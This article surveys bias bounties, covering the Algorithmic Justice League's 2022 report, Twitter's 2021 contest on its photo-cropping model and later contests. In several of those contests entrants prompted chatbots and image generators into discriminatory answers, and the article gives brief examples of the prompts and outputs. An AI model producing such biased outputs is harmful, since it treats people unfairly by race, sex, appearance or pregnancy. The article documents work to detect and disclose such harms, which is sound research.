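# Bug bounties for algorithmic harms: the Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 report and what followed

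## Bug bounties and Twitter's 2021 contest to find bias

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that Joy Buolamwini founded in 2016, published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a report by Josh Kenway, Camille François, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini. The report examines whether bug bounties, the computer security practice of paying outsiders to report software flaws, can also help find algorithmic harms. These are the harms that automated systems do to people through their design, outputs or use, and bias is the best-known kind. The report's case study is a one-week contest in summer 2021 in which Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the software that cropped its users' photographs.

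### How a security bug bounty works

In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its product, through a standing offer or sometimes a contest. Hundreds of organisations run one, including Google, Starbucks and the US Department of Defense. The organisation first publishes a scope, which lists the websites and apps that outsiders may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for, and the methods it forbids. X, formerly Twitter, disqualifies a report if the finder opened other users' private information while testing, or forwarded the output of an automated tool without checking it.

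Someone who finds a flaw within the scope reports it in enough detail for the company's staff to reproduce it. Staff then triage incoming reports, sorting them by validity and severity and deciding who must act on them. At X, severity depends on how much damage the flaw could do and how likely that damage is, and a panel sets the payment. Only the first person to report a flaw is paid. Engineers repair the flaw before or after the payment, and the finder may then be free to publish. X rejects reports from people who go public before it has closed the case. Security researchers use the term "coordinated disclosure" when the finder and the company agree on when and how to publish, though many companies keep the right to refuse publication altogether.

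Few organisations do all of this alone. A bounty platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, runs programmes for client organisations. It hosts the rules, receives the reports, often does the first round of triage and passes on the money. It also provides an existing crowd of hackers, with training materials and tools. But the client pays the platform, and Kenway and colleagues concluded that this tends to make the platform favour the client in decisions such as whether a finder may publish.

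Bug bounties suit security because staff can usually check whether a report is valid by testing whether the attack works. The company also has a clear motive to pay, since a criminal who found the flaw first could cost it far more than the bounty. With bias, both the validity of a report and the motive to pay are less clear.

### From security flaws to bias

In May 2018 Amit Elazari Bar On, a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, proposed an "algorithmic bug bounty" in *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*. Researchers who audit algorithms from outside often set up false accounts or copy data from websites in bulk, which exposed them to legal threats under US anti-hacking law. Security researchers worked under the same law, but many companies had started paying them under contract instead of suing them. Elazari Bar On wanted a similar arrangement for "bias bugs", open to ordinary users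 as well as specialists, and conceded that it would take years before such a bug cost a company as much as a massive data breach. Until then, companies might start with unpaid reporting channels or a handful of invited researchers.

In August, JB Rubinovitz published a more practical sketch, *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*. Large companies already had systems for receiving and paying for security reports, so Rubinovitz suggested that they use them for bias too. The average company on HackerOne then paid $100 to $1,000 per flaw, while Google paid up to $31,337 and had spent $3 million on bounties in 2016. Rubinovitz expected many false reports and some reluctance to hire staff to sort them. Rubinovitz also thought that governments could require such programmes, most easily for software that they use themselves. Under the proposal, each company would decide what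 counts as bias according to its own values.

Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors took up the idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), recommending "bias and safety bounties". A safety bounty pays people for showing that an AI system can be made to behave dangerously or against its developer's policy. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) summarises the proposal as having six matters to settle: payment rates that match severity, a process for soliciting and assessing reports, timely disclosure, a usable way to submit a report, a process for repairs, and safeguards against perverse incentives. Brundage and colleagues thought that some reports would deserve payment even if nobody could offer an immediate fix, and warned that bounties alone could not make a system trustworthy.

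The Algorithmic Justice League approached bug bounties from the perspective of people harmed by algorithms. Buolamwini met François, a researcher on technology and human rights, at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre in Bellagio, Italy. The idea of applying bug bounties to algorithmic harms "emerged naturally" from their conversation there, François recalled in the Rockefeller Foundation's *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI*. They and Costanza-Chock led the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project, later renamed Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH). The 2022 report came out of this project.

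The change of name reflects a wider aim, as CRASH was meant to explore bounties as one of several tools for preventing, reporting and redressing harm. The Algorithmic Justice League's example cases for CRASH include a teacher who loses a job after an automated assessment tool produces a low rating, and a tenant who cannot get into their own home because of a facial recognition lock. Unlike a bounty hunter, who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward, the teacher has already been harmed and needs to find out whether an algorithm was responsible, prove it, and reach a lawyer or journalist who can help.

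### The cropping algorithm and the contest

Twitter's contest grew out of complaints that users made without being paid. On Friday 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the site's image previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Thousands of people joined in over the weekend, and users ran their own tests. One posted pictures of Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama together to see whose face the preview would keep.

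Twitter, which had about 200 million daily users, had used the software behind the previews since January 2018. The software predicted saliency, or how likely each part of a picture is to draw a viewer's eye. Its developers had trained it on eye-tracking data, which records where people look in an image. The model assigned a score to every region of a picture, as The Next Web (2021) explained, and the software built the crop around the highest-scoring point. If two faces were far apart in a tall photograph, a small difference in score could therefore determine which one appeared in the preview.

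Twitter's machine learning ethics team, known as META, spent four months testing the cropping model and found that it favoured women over men and white people over Black people. In May 2021 the company published the analysis with its code and partly retired the algorithm. Phones began showing photographs of standard proportions uncropped, while automatic cropping continued elsewhere on the site. Kyra Yee, a research engineer on the team, thought the study decent but narrow, since it reduced race to Black and white and did not examine many other possible biases.

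Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, had first thought of a bias contest at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference, three years earlier. The idea reached the team in June 2021, and the team had about four weeks to plan and run the event to fit the schedule of the conference's AI Village. Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty competition, and took entries through HackerOne from 30 July to 6 August. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. The company again shared the saliency model and the code that turned its predictions into crops, so entrants could test as many images as they liked on their own machines.

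Entrants had to describe the harm, why it mattered and how they had tested for it, and propose a score under Twitter's published rubric. They also had to link to code and data that the judges could use to reproduce the result. Entries had to make a substantial new contribution beyond the company's own paper. Twitter offered $7,000 in prizes: $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for third, plus $1,000 each for the most innovative and the most generalisable entry.

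Twitter had received eight entries a few hours before the deadline and about thirty by the next morning. The ethics team had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before handing them over to four judges: Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation, Patrick Hall of the law firm Bnh.ai, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security.

First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at EPFL in Lausanne. As The Verge's *Twitter's photo-cropping algorithm prefers young, beautiful, and light-skinned faces* reported, Kulynych used StyleGAN2, a program that generates realistic artificial faces, to make versions of faces that differed in particular traits, then compared the saliency scores Twitter's model gave them. Photographs of two real people differ in lighting, pose and background as well as skin colour, so a gap between their scores is hard to interpret. Comparing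 altered versions of the same face comes close to a controlled comparison, to the extent that the generator can change one trait without changing the others. Scores rose for faces that looked slimmer, younger, smoother-skinned and more stereotypically feminine, and for light or warm skin tones.

Other entrants found biases that the company's own tests had not covered. According to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*, the firm Halt AI showed that the software tended to crop out elderly and disabled people, and the researcher Roya Pakzad showed that it favoured Latin over Arabic script. People in wheelchairs rarely made it into the crop, and previews of memes were more likely to keep the English text. The prize for innovation went to an entrant who tested emojis and found that the software gave higher scores to those with lighter skin.

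That is a broad range of findings for roughly thirty entries in a week, and it supports the organisers' main argument for the format, which was their conclusion in Twitter's own write-up that they could not solve such problems alone. It is harder to judge how solid each finding was. Twitter named a winner only eight days after announcing the contest, and Kulynych voiced some concern about how such a timetable affects rigour. But Kulynych also saw an advantage in speed. Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* records a tweet in which Kulynych said that harmful software would otherwise stay in use for years while people gathered rigorous proof.

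### How Twitter scored a harm

The rubric was the hardest part to build. Chowdhury told Tech Brew (2021) that researchers had written a good deal on the types of bias and harm, but very little that broke them into separate items and put a value on each. Yee observed that an attack in a security programme either works or fails, whereas people disagree about what is harmful or fair.

Twitter set a base score for each type of harm, which the judges then raised or lowered with multipliers. Denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more base points than reputational, psychological or economic harm. Unintentional harms, which arise when someone posts an ordinary picture in good faith, earned more than intentional ones, which require a picture doctored to exploit the algorithm.

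The multipliers covered the severity of the damage, the number of users affected, and whether the entrant had measured the harm along more than one axis of identity, such as race and gender together. The judges also considered how likely an unintentional harm was to occur, or how little skill an attacker would need to cause an intentional one. The remaining multipliers covered how well the entrant justified the harm's importance and the method, how conclusively the evidence showed the risk, and how creative the work was.

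This example uses Twitter's scoring structure with invented values to show how the parts interact. Suppose one entrant finds that previews push older people's faces slightly off-centre, a small annoyance for tens of millions of users. Another finds that people with a rare facial condition disappear entirely from group photographs, which affects a few thousand people. Both harms are unintentional and count as underrepresentation, so they share a base score of 20. The entries are also equal in likelihood and quality.

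| Harm (invented values) | Base | Severity | Users affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and widespread | 20 | × 1.0 | × 1.5 | 30 |
| Severe, small group | 20 | × 1.4 | × 1.0 | 28 |

The slight harm scores higher because the base scores are equal and its advantage in the number of people affected, 1.5 to 1, exceeds the severe harm's advantage in severity, 1.4 to 1. The entrant with the severe case could still win by showing that the effect is worse for women with the condition. That would add a second axis of identity, and a multiplier of 1.2 for it would raise the score to 33.6. The ranking therefore depends on the range Twitter allowed for each multiplier, and small changes to those ranges can reverse it.

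Costanza-Chock, who followed the contest for the Algorithmic Justice League, praised the rubric for giving credit to work on more than one marginalised community and to explanations of why a bias would hurt people in practice. They objected to the extra points for harms that affected more people. They told Tech Brew that the worst harms often fall on small groups, and that as a trans person they belonged to one that the scoring would steer researchers away from. Giving some weight to numbers is defensible, because a harm that reaches more people does more damage in total. But entrants had only one week and had to choose where to look, and the rubric gave them less reason to look for harms that affect few people.

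Members of Twitter's ethics team felt strongly about some entries that had scored too low to win under the rubric, so they created honourable mentions on the spot to recognise them. Kenway and colleagues asked for clearer definitions of the rubric's terms and a stronger justification of its weights. They also regretted that Twitter had not published the winning entries' scores, calling it "a missed opportunity for transparency". Chowdhury had said in Marketplace's *Twitter wants bounty hunters to help fix its image cropping algorithm* that the rubric was public so that others could adopt it. Without those scores, though, other organisations could see the criteria but not how the four judges had applied them.

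### Pay, access and the choice of target

Many people thought the prizes were too small. The Verge's *After accusations, Twitter will pay hackers to find biases* noted that Twitter's security programme paid $7,700 for a flaw that let an attacker take over an account, which is more than the bias contest's whole prize fund. A contest also pays only its winners, however good the other entries are, whereas a security programme pays for each new and valid report. Around 25 entrants received nothing. The fund averaged about $230 per entry, for work that included writing code and assembling test images.

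The mathematician and bias researcher Paola Lopez focused her criticism on this unpaid work. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Addressing the power struggles of combating algorithmic bias* (2023), she described how Twitter collected submissions from all over the world and paid for only five. She credited the ethics team with doing what it could inside a corporation, and thought the format was promising if organisers paid people adequately.

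Kenway and colleagues pointed out that Twitter gave neither money nor formal recognition to the users whose complaints had started the affair in 2020. Chowdhury had made much the same point about such users in general, saying that companies were "essentially getting free labor" from them. Those users could not have won the contest by resubmitting their original discovery, because the contest rewarded only findings that went beyond Twitter's own paper, which had begun with their complaints.

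In 2021, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, writing for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, asked why a company would pay so little for reports of bias when it pays well for reports of security flaws. According to Kucenko and colleagues, his answer was that a security flaw threatens a company with financial loss and regulatory penalties, while the people harmed by a biased algorithm are not its paying customers and regulators seldom enforce the rules on their behalf. AlgorithmWatch's summary was that the contest "mostly reveals the impotence of regulators". Elazari Bar On had foreseen this obstacle in 2018, and a bigger prize fund would not remove it, since a company without a motive to pay can stop whenever it likes.

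Kayser-Bril also considered the cropping tool less important than the systems that ordered users' timelines and targeted advertisements, which stayed closed. Kenway and colleagues thought the experiment could have wide-reaching value but judged the cropping tool a low-risk target. Users had already exposed the problem, Twitter had published its own findings and withdrawn part of the software, and the code was open, so the company gave away no trade secrets. A contest on a live, profitable system would have been riskier for the company and would have shown whether it would fix the problems entrants found.

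Opinions differ on how much access entrants had. Kucenko and colleagues class the contest as open-box, meaning that participants received more than the public normally gets, in this case the model and the cropping code. Lopez considered the access limited because entrants could feed in images and obtain heat maps, scores and crops, but could see little of how the tool produced them. Both descriptions can be true, since running the model freely is enough to show that it scores some faces higher than others but helps much less in explaining why. Lopez also drew a political conclusion. Users had accused Twitter of bias, and by hosting the contest the company took over their language and, as Lopez argued in a later chapter, "effectively stabilized its position".

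For other companies, the more immediate worry was publicity. Headlines did focus on the biases, with NBC News calling the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic. Chowdhury still hoped to make the contest a permanent programme, which she expected to need a lot of investment. Under the original rules, Twitter's security programme would close bias reports as "Not Applicable", so there was no channel for paid reports after the contest ended. Twitter later broke up the ethics team, and Kucenko and colleagues found no further public bias bounty from the company.

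## The 2022 report: its method, design choices and recommendations

When Kenway and colleagues wrote the report for the Algorithmic Justice League, Twitter's contest was the only bias bounty anyone had run publicly, so most of their evidence came from computer security. They interviewed leading practitioners, including the chief executive and chief technology officer of HackerOne and the researchers who ran Hack the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense's 2016 bounty. They also studied the Twitter contest, reviewed the literature, and examined past and present ways of reporting security flaws. They wanted to know whether bounties could build a community of researchers, help a young field develop its methods, and make the industry more transparent and accountable.

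The report's method is a reasonable way to learn how bounty programmes work and where experienced people think they go wrong. It cannot show how many algorithmic harms a bounty would uncover, or how often companies would repair them. That would take results from several programmes and a comparison with another method, such as a commissioned audit. Some interviewees had a commercial interest, since HackerOne sells bounty programmes, although the report's criticism of platforms suggests that it stayed independent of them. The title of François and Costanza-Chock's (2022) talk on the findings, *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, fairly summarises how much they expected from bounties.

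### Seven design levers

The report breaks a bounty programme down into seven "design levers", the choices that distinguish one programme from another. Kucenko and colleagues reproduce the full list. The last column of the table sets each lever for a bounty on a hypothetical company's tenant-scoring software. The company sells landlords a score for each rental applicant, based on credit history, eviction cases and criminal records, and most of these landlords reject anyone below a cut-off.

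| Design lever | Options | Setting for the tenant-screening bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Target entities | Only organisations that consent, or others too | The screening company, with its consent |
| Compensation | Non-monetary, bounty, contract or employment | Bounties, plus contracts with two tenants' groups |
| Disclosure | Delayed full, coordinated or none | Finders may publish after 90 days |
| Participation | Public or invite-only | Public |
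| Management | By a platform, in-house or mixed | Mixed |
| Duration | Ongoing or time-limited | Ongoing |
| Scope and access | Constrained to expansive; closed-box to open-box | Any unfair rejection; a test version of the software |

A target's consent gives testers permission to probe the system and someone who can repair it. But a company that suspects its score discriminates has good reason not to take part. François played down the fear of a backlash, telling McGirt and Vanian (2022), in *A strategy to minimize bias in A.I. that any company can use*, that "Twitter did it, Twitter's fine". Twitter had already withdrawn much of the feature it offered for testing, so its experience offers little reassurance to a company still selling its product. A tenants' group could instead run what the report calls an adversarial programme and accept reports about any screening company, though its testers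 would have no promise of access, repair or legal protection. In the example, the company's consent allows reports about its score, but not about competitors that declined to take part or the landlords, who choose the cut-off.

A bounty pays only for findings, whereas a contract pays for the work regardless of what it finds. Employment adds a salary and benefits, but under both contracts and employment, the organisation chooses who does the testing. Paying only the first finder makes sense in security, where a second report of the same vulnerability adds little. In tenant screening, a second renter with the same complaint is evidence that the first case was not a fluke, but a bounty alone would pay that renter nothing. The example includes contracts so that tenants' groups can spend months collecting similar cases.

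Under delayed full disclosure, finders may publish after a set period without the company's approval. Coordinated disclosure and non-disclosure both give the company a say, and companies are more willing to join when they control what is published. In security, delay is also safer, because attackers can use a flaw that engineers have not yet repaired. That danger is smaller with a tenant-screening score. Some applicants might learn to game the score, but publication would mostly help rejected renters challenge the decision. The 90-day limit lets renters' lawyers see the findings, but it probably deters some companies from joining.

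Open participation allows reports from people who have never tested software before, such as a renter whom tenant-screening software has wrongly linked to someone else's eviction record. It also brings in complaints about accurate rejections, and staff have to read them all. Invite-only security programmes tend to receive better reports and fewer duplicates, but organisers can invite only people they already know of.

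A platform would save the company administrative work, but the platform's triage staff know security, and few would recognise a breach of housing law. In the example, the company therefore uses a platform to collect reports and pay rewards, and has a housing lawyer help its own staff judge the reports. This arrangement would still miss renters who would never open an account on a hacking website.

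A time-limited contest has a predictable cost and attracts attention, but it tests only the version of the software in use at the time. The screening company adds court records and adjusts its model all year. An ongoing programme could catch a fault introduced by an update, as long as the company keeps paying people to read the reports.

What testers can find depends heavily on their access. With closed-box access, which is the same access the public has, a tester would have to apply for real flats one at a time. A test version that accepts invented applicants would let the tester change only a surname and compare the two scores. The broad scope, "any unfair rejection", is harder to deliver because it covers landlords' cut-offs. The landlords have not agreed to receive reports, and the company may have no power to change their decisions. An organiser who wanted those reports would have to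 get the landlords' consent or accept reports about them without it.

### Bounties that had already gone beyond security

Alongside the levers, the report presents five findings, each with a recommendation. Kenway and colleagues found that a few organisations had begun to pay for reports of socio-technical problems, which arise from how people and software affect each other and not from faulty code alone. These programmes had developed without a plan, and nobody had established good practice. The authors expected more such programmes to appear and recommended that organisations prepare.

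One of the report's examples comes from Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*, which bans players for cheating in its online games. Some players complained that its anti-cheat system had banned them wrongly. In September 2018 Rockstar offered $10,000 to any researcher who could identify a wrongful ban that its staff could reproduce. Its security bounties started at $150. In the bounty terms, Rockstar suggested testing some of the players' theories, such as that ordinary voice-chat software triggered bans, or that players could get someone banned by flooding the company with reports. Evans (2019), in *Rockstar Games launches new HackerOne program*, noted the company's position that it had found no wrongful ban in six years. The June 2025 terms still contained the offer, and the company still maintained that it had seen no evidence of a wrongful ban.

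The software may not make such mistakes, but if it does, the rules would hide many of them. Researchers need an invitation, may use only their own accounts, and may not discuss their findings outside the programme. If the software wrongly banned one player in 50,000, a researcher with ten test accounts would almost certainly never find a case. Players who had been wrongly banned could not submit their own cases, because Rockstar refuses to review complaints about existing bans.

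Facebook and Google paid for a different kind of report, on the misuse of user data. Facebook started its Data Abuse Bounty after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users through an app. According to Facebook's parent company, Meta (2021), the program rewards people who report app developers for misusing Facebook data. Google's 2019 equivalent covered Android apps, Chrome extensions and software that connects to Google accounts. PortSwigger's *New web targets for the discerning hacker* gives its top reward as $50,000.

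In both data-abuse programmes, reports accuse outside developers rather than the company that pays. Facebook loses little by removing a dishonest developer's app, whereas a report of bias in its own ranking of posts would accuse Facebook itself, which decides on the payment. The programmes also have a written standard to apply, since developers accept terms on what they may do with users' data. The programmes are good evidence that people will hunt for misconduct as well as faulty code, but much weaker evidence on whether a company will pay to hear about harms it caused. Kenway and colleagues also mention Corellium, which supported work on whether mobile software protected privacy as well as its makers claimed.

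### From report to repair

The report also finds that the appeal of bounties can obscure how much other work security depends on. Security teams look for weaknesses throughout a product's life, from design to maintenance, and a bounty is only one part of that. Kenway and colleagues recommend treating algorithmic harms in the same way. They write that organisations need "digestive systems" that can prioritise, assess and act on reports of harm.

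Even ordinary software flaws can be hard to get fixed. For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 managers of security bounty programmes at 10 organisations. Once staff had confirmed a flaw, the manager still had to find the colleague responsible for the product and persuade them to fix it. Some colleagues denied that the flaw mattered, and others insisted that it was somebody else's responsibility. One manager likened the conversation to telling people that "they have an ugly baby". Another had to fight the company's developers to get them to accept a 90-day deadline.

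Responsibility for a biased tenant score would be harder to assign. The cause might lie in the court records the company buys, in its own model or in a landlord's cut-off, and the people responsible for these work for different organisations. A company can also fix a reported case without fixing its cause. *Observations on managed bug bounty programs* (2017), by a security researcher, complains that many companies on Bugcrowd patched each reported bug without asking what it revealed about the design. The screening company could likewise correct one renter's record and keep the matching rule that produced the error.

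Poor handling of reports also affects the people who send them. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* (2023), a study of security bounty hunters, found that their biggest challenge was unresponsive companies and disputes. Someone who has lost a home or a job has less reason than a professional hunter to persist with a company that does not reply.

### Who takes part and how they are paid

Kenway and colleagues credit bounty platforms with nurturing communities whose members develop and share their own resources. They recommend similar resources for people who study algorithmic harms. They also warn against emphasizing technical skill so much that community advocates and people from outside computer science stay away.

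Plantin and Hurel found that much of this community-building falls to the client's staff. One team visited universities to find and teach students, and another gave hackers detailed technical briefings so they could start testing a complicated product. Managers recruited through social media and industry events as well as through the platform. This suggests that hiring a platform will not by itself bring housing advocates or rejected renters to a bias bounty. Someone has to find them, explain the system and learn from them what counts as a harm.

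The authors found that a few platforms dominate the bug bounty market, that those platforms' contributors lack diversity, and that pay ranges "from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". They recommend a serious effort to recruit and keep a diverse group of researchers and community advocates, and to pay them fairly.

Ellis and Stevens reached a similar view from the workers' side in *Bounty Everything* (2022), a study for the research institute Data & Society. Columbia University, which announced a joint launch for the two reports, said the study drew on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts. Ellis and Stevens describe bounty hunting as piecework, paid per bug on terms that vary greatly between companies. Hackers told them that programmes seemed willing to take on a diverse workforce but denied it the job security and access that core security staff enjoy. A programme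 that followed the League's recommendation could likewise recruit widely among the people whom algorithms harm and still leave them with the least secure work.

Figures from security bounties support the worry about pay. By mid-December 2021, Meta had received about 25,000 reports that year and paid for more than 800 of them, or roughly 3%. Many of the others were probably mistaken or duplicates, but people had still spent time on them. Rewards also go disproportionately to a few people. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, discusses data from HackerOne and Facebook in which the 7% of participants who had sold ten or more bugs received 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%. A hunter who tests many products can make up for unpaid reports with paid ones, but a renter with only one rejection to report can't. This is a good argument for paying people for their time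 when a programme needs their experience.

### Who decides what the public learns

The remaining recommendation is to protect outside researchers, including those who investigate a company against its will, and to guarantee some form of public disclosure. It was a response to companies' right to refuse publication and the platforms' tendency to side with their clients. Several groups have proposed safe harbour rules for AI research since 2022.

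Some security researchers had already complained about this secrecy. An investigation by the trade publication CSO featured Jonathan Leitschuh, who had found a flaw in the video-calling software Zoom and been offered a bounty if he signed a non-disclosure agreement. He objected that platforms did not hold companies to a 90-day deadline for disclosure. Stevens made a broader point in *Report Launch*, a post about *Bounty Everything*, describing an industry that "encloses flaws".

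The managers in Plantin and Hurel's study gave a milder account. They usually negotiated publication directly with the hacker, and sometimes asked to comment on a draft blog post. Hackers had some power too, and many reports to one company opened with a warning that the finder would publish within 90 days. Most managers wanted the platform to stay out of the relationship unless a dispute needed a mediator. This shifts some responsibility from the platform to the client, but the report's concern remains, because a platform that stays out leaves a lone researcher to bargain with a company, and researchers in private programmes have most likely signed non-disclosure agreements. The managers may also have been unusually content, since Plantin and Hurel found some of them through customer testimonials on the platforms' websites.

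Secrecy does more damage with algorithmic harms than with most security flaws. If a company quietly patches a security hole that nobody has exploited, its users are safe even if they never hear of it. But if it quietly corrects a tenant-screening score, it protects only future applicants. People already rejected because of the faulty score need to know about the fault before they can appeal or sue, so publication is part of the remedy.

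### Where the comparison with security breaks down

A security flaw is normally a mistake, and the company wants to fix it once someone has demonstrated it. But some algorithmic harms come from software that does what its owner intended. Suppose the screening company counts every eviction case against an applicant, including cases that the tenant won, because landlords prefer tenants who have never been to court. The company could reject a report about this as intended behaviour, since the practice is a selling point. Kucenko and colleagues note that a bias bounty may reveal the need to rebuild or withdraw a system, against the company's economic interest. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) adds that companies often carry out audits defensively, in response to criticism.

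The report's partial answer to this is to let people investigate without the company's consent and to make findings public. The Algorithmic Justice League went further in CRASH, which explored how to route reports to people outside the company, such as community organisers. Such outside pressure may change a company's mind, but a bounty that the company runs under its own rules probably will not.

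Algorithmic harm is also hard to define. When Raji presented the League's early research at the Mozilla Festival, she acknowledged that there was no single definition and no settled method for detecting bias, as *The new weapon in the fight against biased algorithms* reported. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) described harm reporting in AI as still ad hoc, with no structured process for disclosing or addressing flaws. Even when everyone agrees that a harm exists, there may be no way to fix it without harming other people. If the screening company stopped using eviction cases, its model might rely more on credit history and reject more young people and recent immigrants, who have had little time to build one.

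Kenway and colleagues respond with advice on process, such as the clearer scoring they wanted from Twitter. That would make decisions more consistent and easier to contest, but it would not settle whose definition to use when the company and the renters disagree, or which group should bear the harm that an imperfect repair leaves.

Finally, some harms can't be detected from a single case. If the software led landlords to reject 12% of Black applicants and 6% of white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories, no applicant could see that gap from their own rejection. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester would need about 350 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the 5% significance level. Few bounty hunters could assemble 700 real applications.

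The report's open-box option offers a way around this, depending on the kind of access testers get. With a test version, they could submit invented applications to see whether a surname changes the score, but they could not detect a gap that arises because courts and police hold more records on one group than on another. For that, they would need the rejection rates of real applicants, which the company would have to agree to release.

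## Bias bounties since 2022: contests, a mathematical framework and objections

At first, Twitter's contest looked like the start of a trend. RetailWire's *Companies place ‘bias bounties’ on AI algorithms* (November 2021) reported that the market research firm Forrester expected at least five large companies to introduce bias bounties in 2022. Forrester's *Predictions 2022* named Google and Microsoft as likely hosts and predicted that banks and healthcare companies would quickly follow. HackerOne told Built In that "a handful" of the technology companies on its platform were exploring bounties for flaws in AI systems.

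The forecast was wrong. In their October 2025 survey, Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool. They had searched Google, Google Scholar and two academic databases between 18 and 24 November 2024 for English-language records from 2017 onwards. To count, a programme had to offer outsiders money for identifying and reporting bias in AI. One researcher screened the results and found five programmes, including Twitter's. All five were time-limited contests run by American organisations. They acknowledge that searching only in English may have hidden programmes elsewhere. A company's private programme could also easily leave no public trace. The other four programmes were as follows.

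| Organiser | Who could enter | What entrants could use | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense (2024) | Anyone in the US | A chatbot, closed-box | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd (from 2024) | Selected researchers | Whatever the client allows | More for worse biases |
| Bias Buccaneers (2022) | No known restrictions | A set of face images | $16,000 |
| Humane Intelligence (from 2024) | Mostly anyone | Datasets | About $10,000 per contest |

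Only the Defense Department and Bugcrowd paid people mainly to find bias in an existing system. The other two organisers, both nonprofits, mostly paid for new models or data.

### Testing existing systems

The Defense Department's contest most resembled Twitter's. For six weeks from 29 January 2024, entrants could chat with an open-source large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and try to make it discriminate. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) quotes the organisers' definition of bias as "a disproportionate impact on a certain federally protected class". This definition gave the judges a firmer standard than Twitter's list of harms, but it left out unfairness that federal law does not cover, such as prejudice against poor people.

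The top three entrants won $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000, and the organisers offered $250 to people who passed a qualifying stage. The remaining $8,000 would cover 32 such payments, so a competent entrant could earn something without winning. Keith Hoodlet, the security professional who took first prize, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!"

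According to DefenseScoop, the department wanted to find unknown risks in language models, starting with open-source chatbots. The department was not testing its own product, so the contest could not show whether an organisation would fix what entrants found. HSToday reported that a second exercise would soon follow, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about it.

Bugcrowd, which helped run that contest, started selling a private version the same year. The client chooses the scope, the duration and how to score severity, and Bugcrowd supplies trusted researchers who are skilled at writing prompts. A company that fears bad headlines may well prefer this. But Kucenko and colleagues could not establish whether the researchers may publish what they find, so the public may not learn about it.

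A university contest shows that outsiders can also test products they do not control. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* describes how students and staff spent four days in November 2023 looking for prompts that drew biased answers from ChatGPT, Midjourney and other public tools. They submitted more than 80 prompts, competing for prizes of $250 to $1,000. One winner asked ChatGPT which of two people was more likely to be trustworthy or employable, describing them only by a physical trait such as height or complexion, and it always chose the person closer to conventional standards of beauty. Another asked Midjourney for computer scientists receiving an award and got pictures of 27 people, only one of whom was a woman. Only members of the university could enter, which may be why the contest is not in the survey. Penn State could publish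 the results but had no power to change the tools.

### Building models and datasets

Bias Buccaneers, whose founders had organised Twitter's contest, ran a different kind of contest in 2022. Entrants received 15,000 computer-generated faces, only some of them labelled, and built a model to identify each face's skin tone, perceived gender and age group. The judges rewarded accuracy, similar accuracy across groups and efficient code. Such a contest can train people to build fairer models, but it reveals nothing about products already in use. Microsoft and Amazon were among the sponsors, according to Orange's *The bounty hunters gunning for algorithmic bias*, so large companies were willing to support a bias contest that did not examine their own systems.

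In an account for the OECD's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, the group reported informal commitments for at least two more contests in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues found no later contest and no announcement of the 2022 winners, and the group's website had stopped working.

Rumman Chowdhury, the former director of Twitter's ethics team, also led Humane Intelligence until 2025. The organization's *Bias Bounty* lists four sets of contests between May 2024 and November 2025. The first used data from an earlier event at which members of the public attacked chatbots. Beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts that produced harmful answers, which is close to testing an existing system. More experienced entrants generated artificial data to fill the gaps, or built a model to predict whether a prompt would cause a harmful answer. Later sets dealt with disguised far-right images, recommendations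 for tree-planting sites in India, and video-conferencing software that works badly for neurodivergent people. The last set ran in autumn 2025, after the survey's search.

In 2026 Humane Intelligence moved its contests to Zindi, a data science platform, to cut costs and standardise scoring. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) offered $10,000 for measuring where an open map of the United States lacks roads, buildings and emergency facilities, with a closing date of 31 October. An entry's rank depended on how closely it matched gap scores the organisers had already calculated. Software also produced a scorecard comparing, for example, tribal and non-tribal areas, but this did not affect the ranking. Only a separate $500 prize rewarded entrants for finding an important pattern the software had missed. Twitter's contest, by contrast, had required entries to present new findings.

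Humane Intelligence has also been planning contests on FarmerChat, an AI assistant for smallholder farmers in sub-Saharan Africa and India. These contests would again test a product that people use.

### Who wins

Four of the five programmes in the survey were open to the public, and the Defense Department's required no coding experience, but Kucenko and colleagues found that the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Exceptions occurred where the task was less technical. One option in the tree-planting set was to write a position paper, and its winners included people with backgrounds in ecology and economics. At Penn State, doctoral students in sociology and mass communications won with prompts that anyone could have typed.

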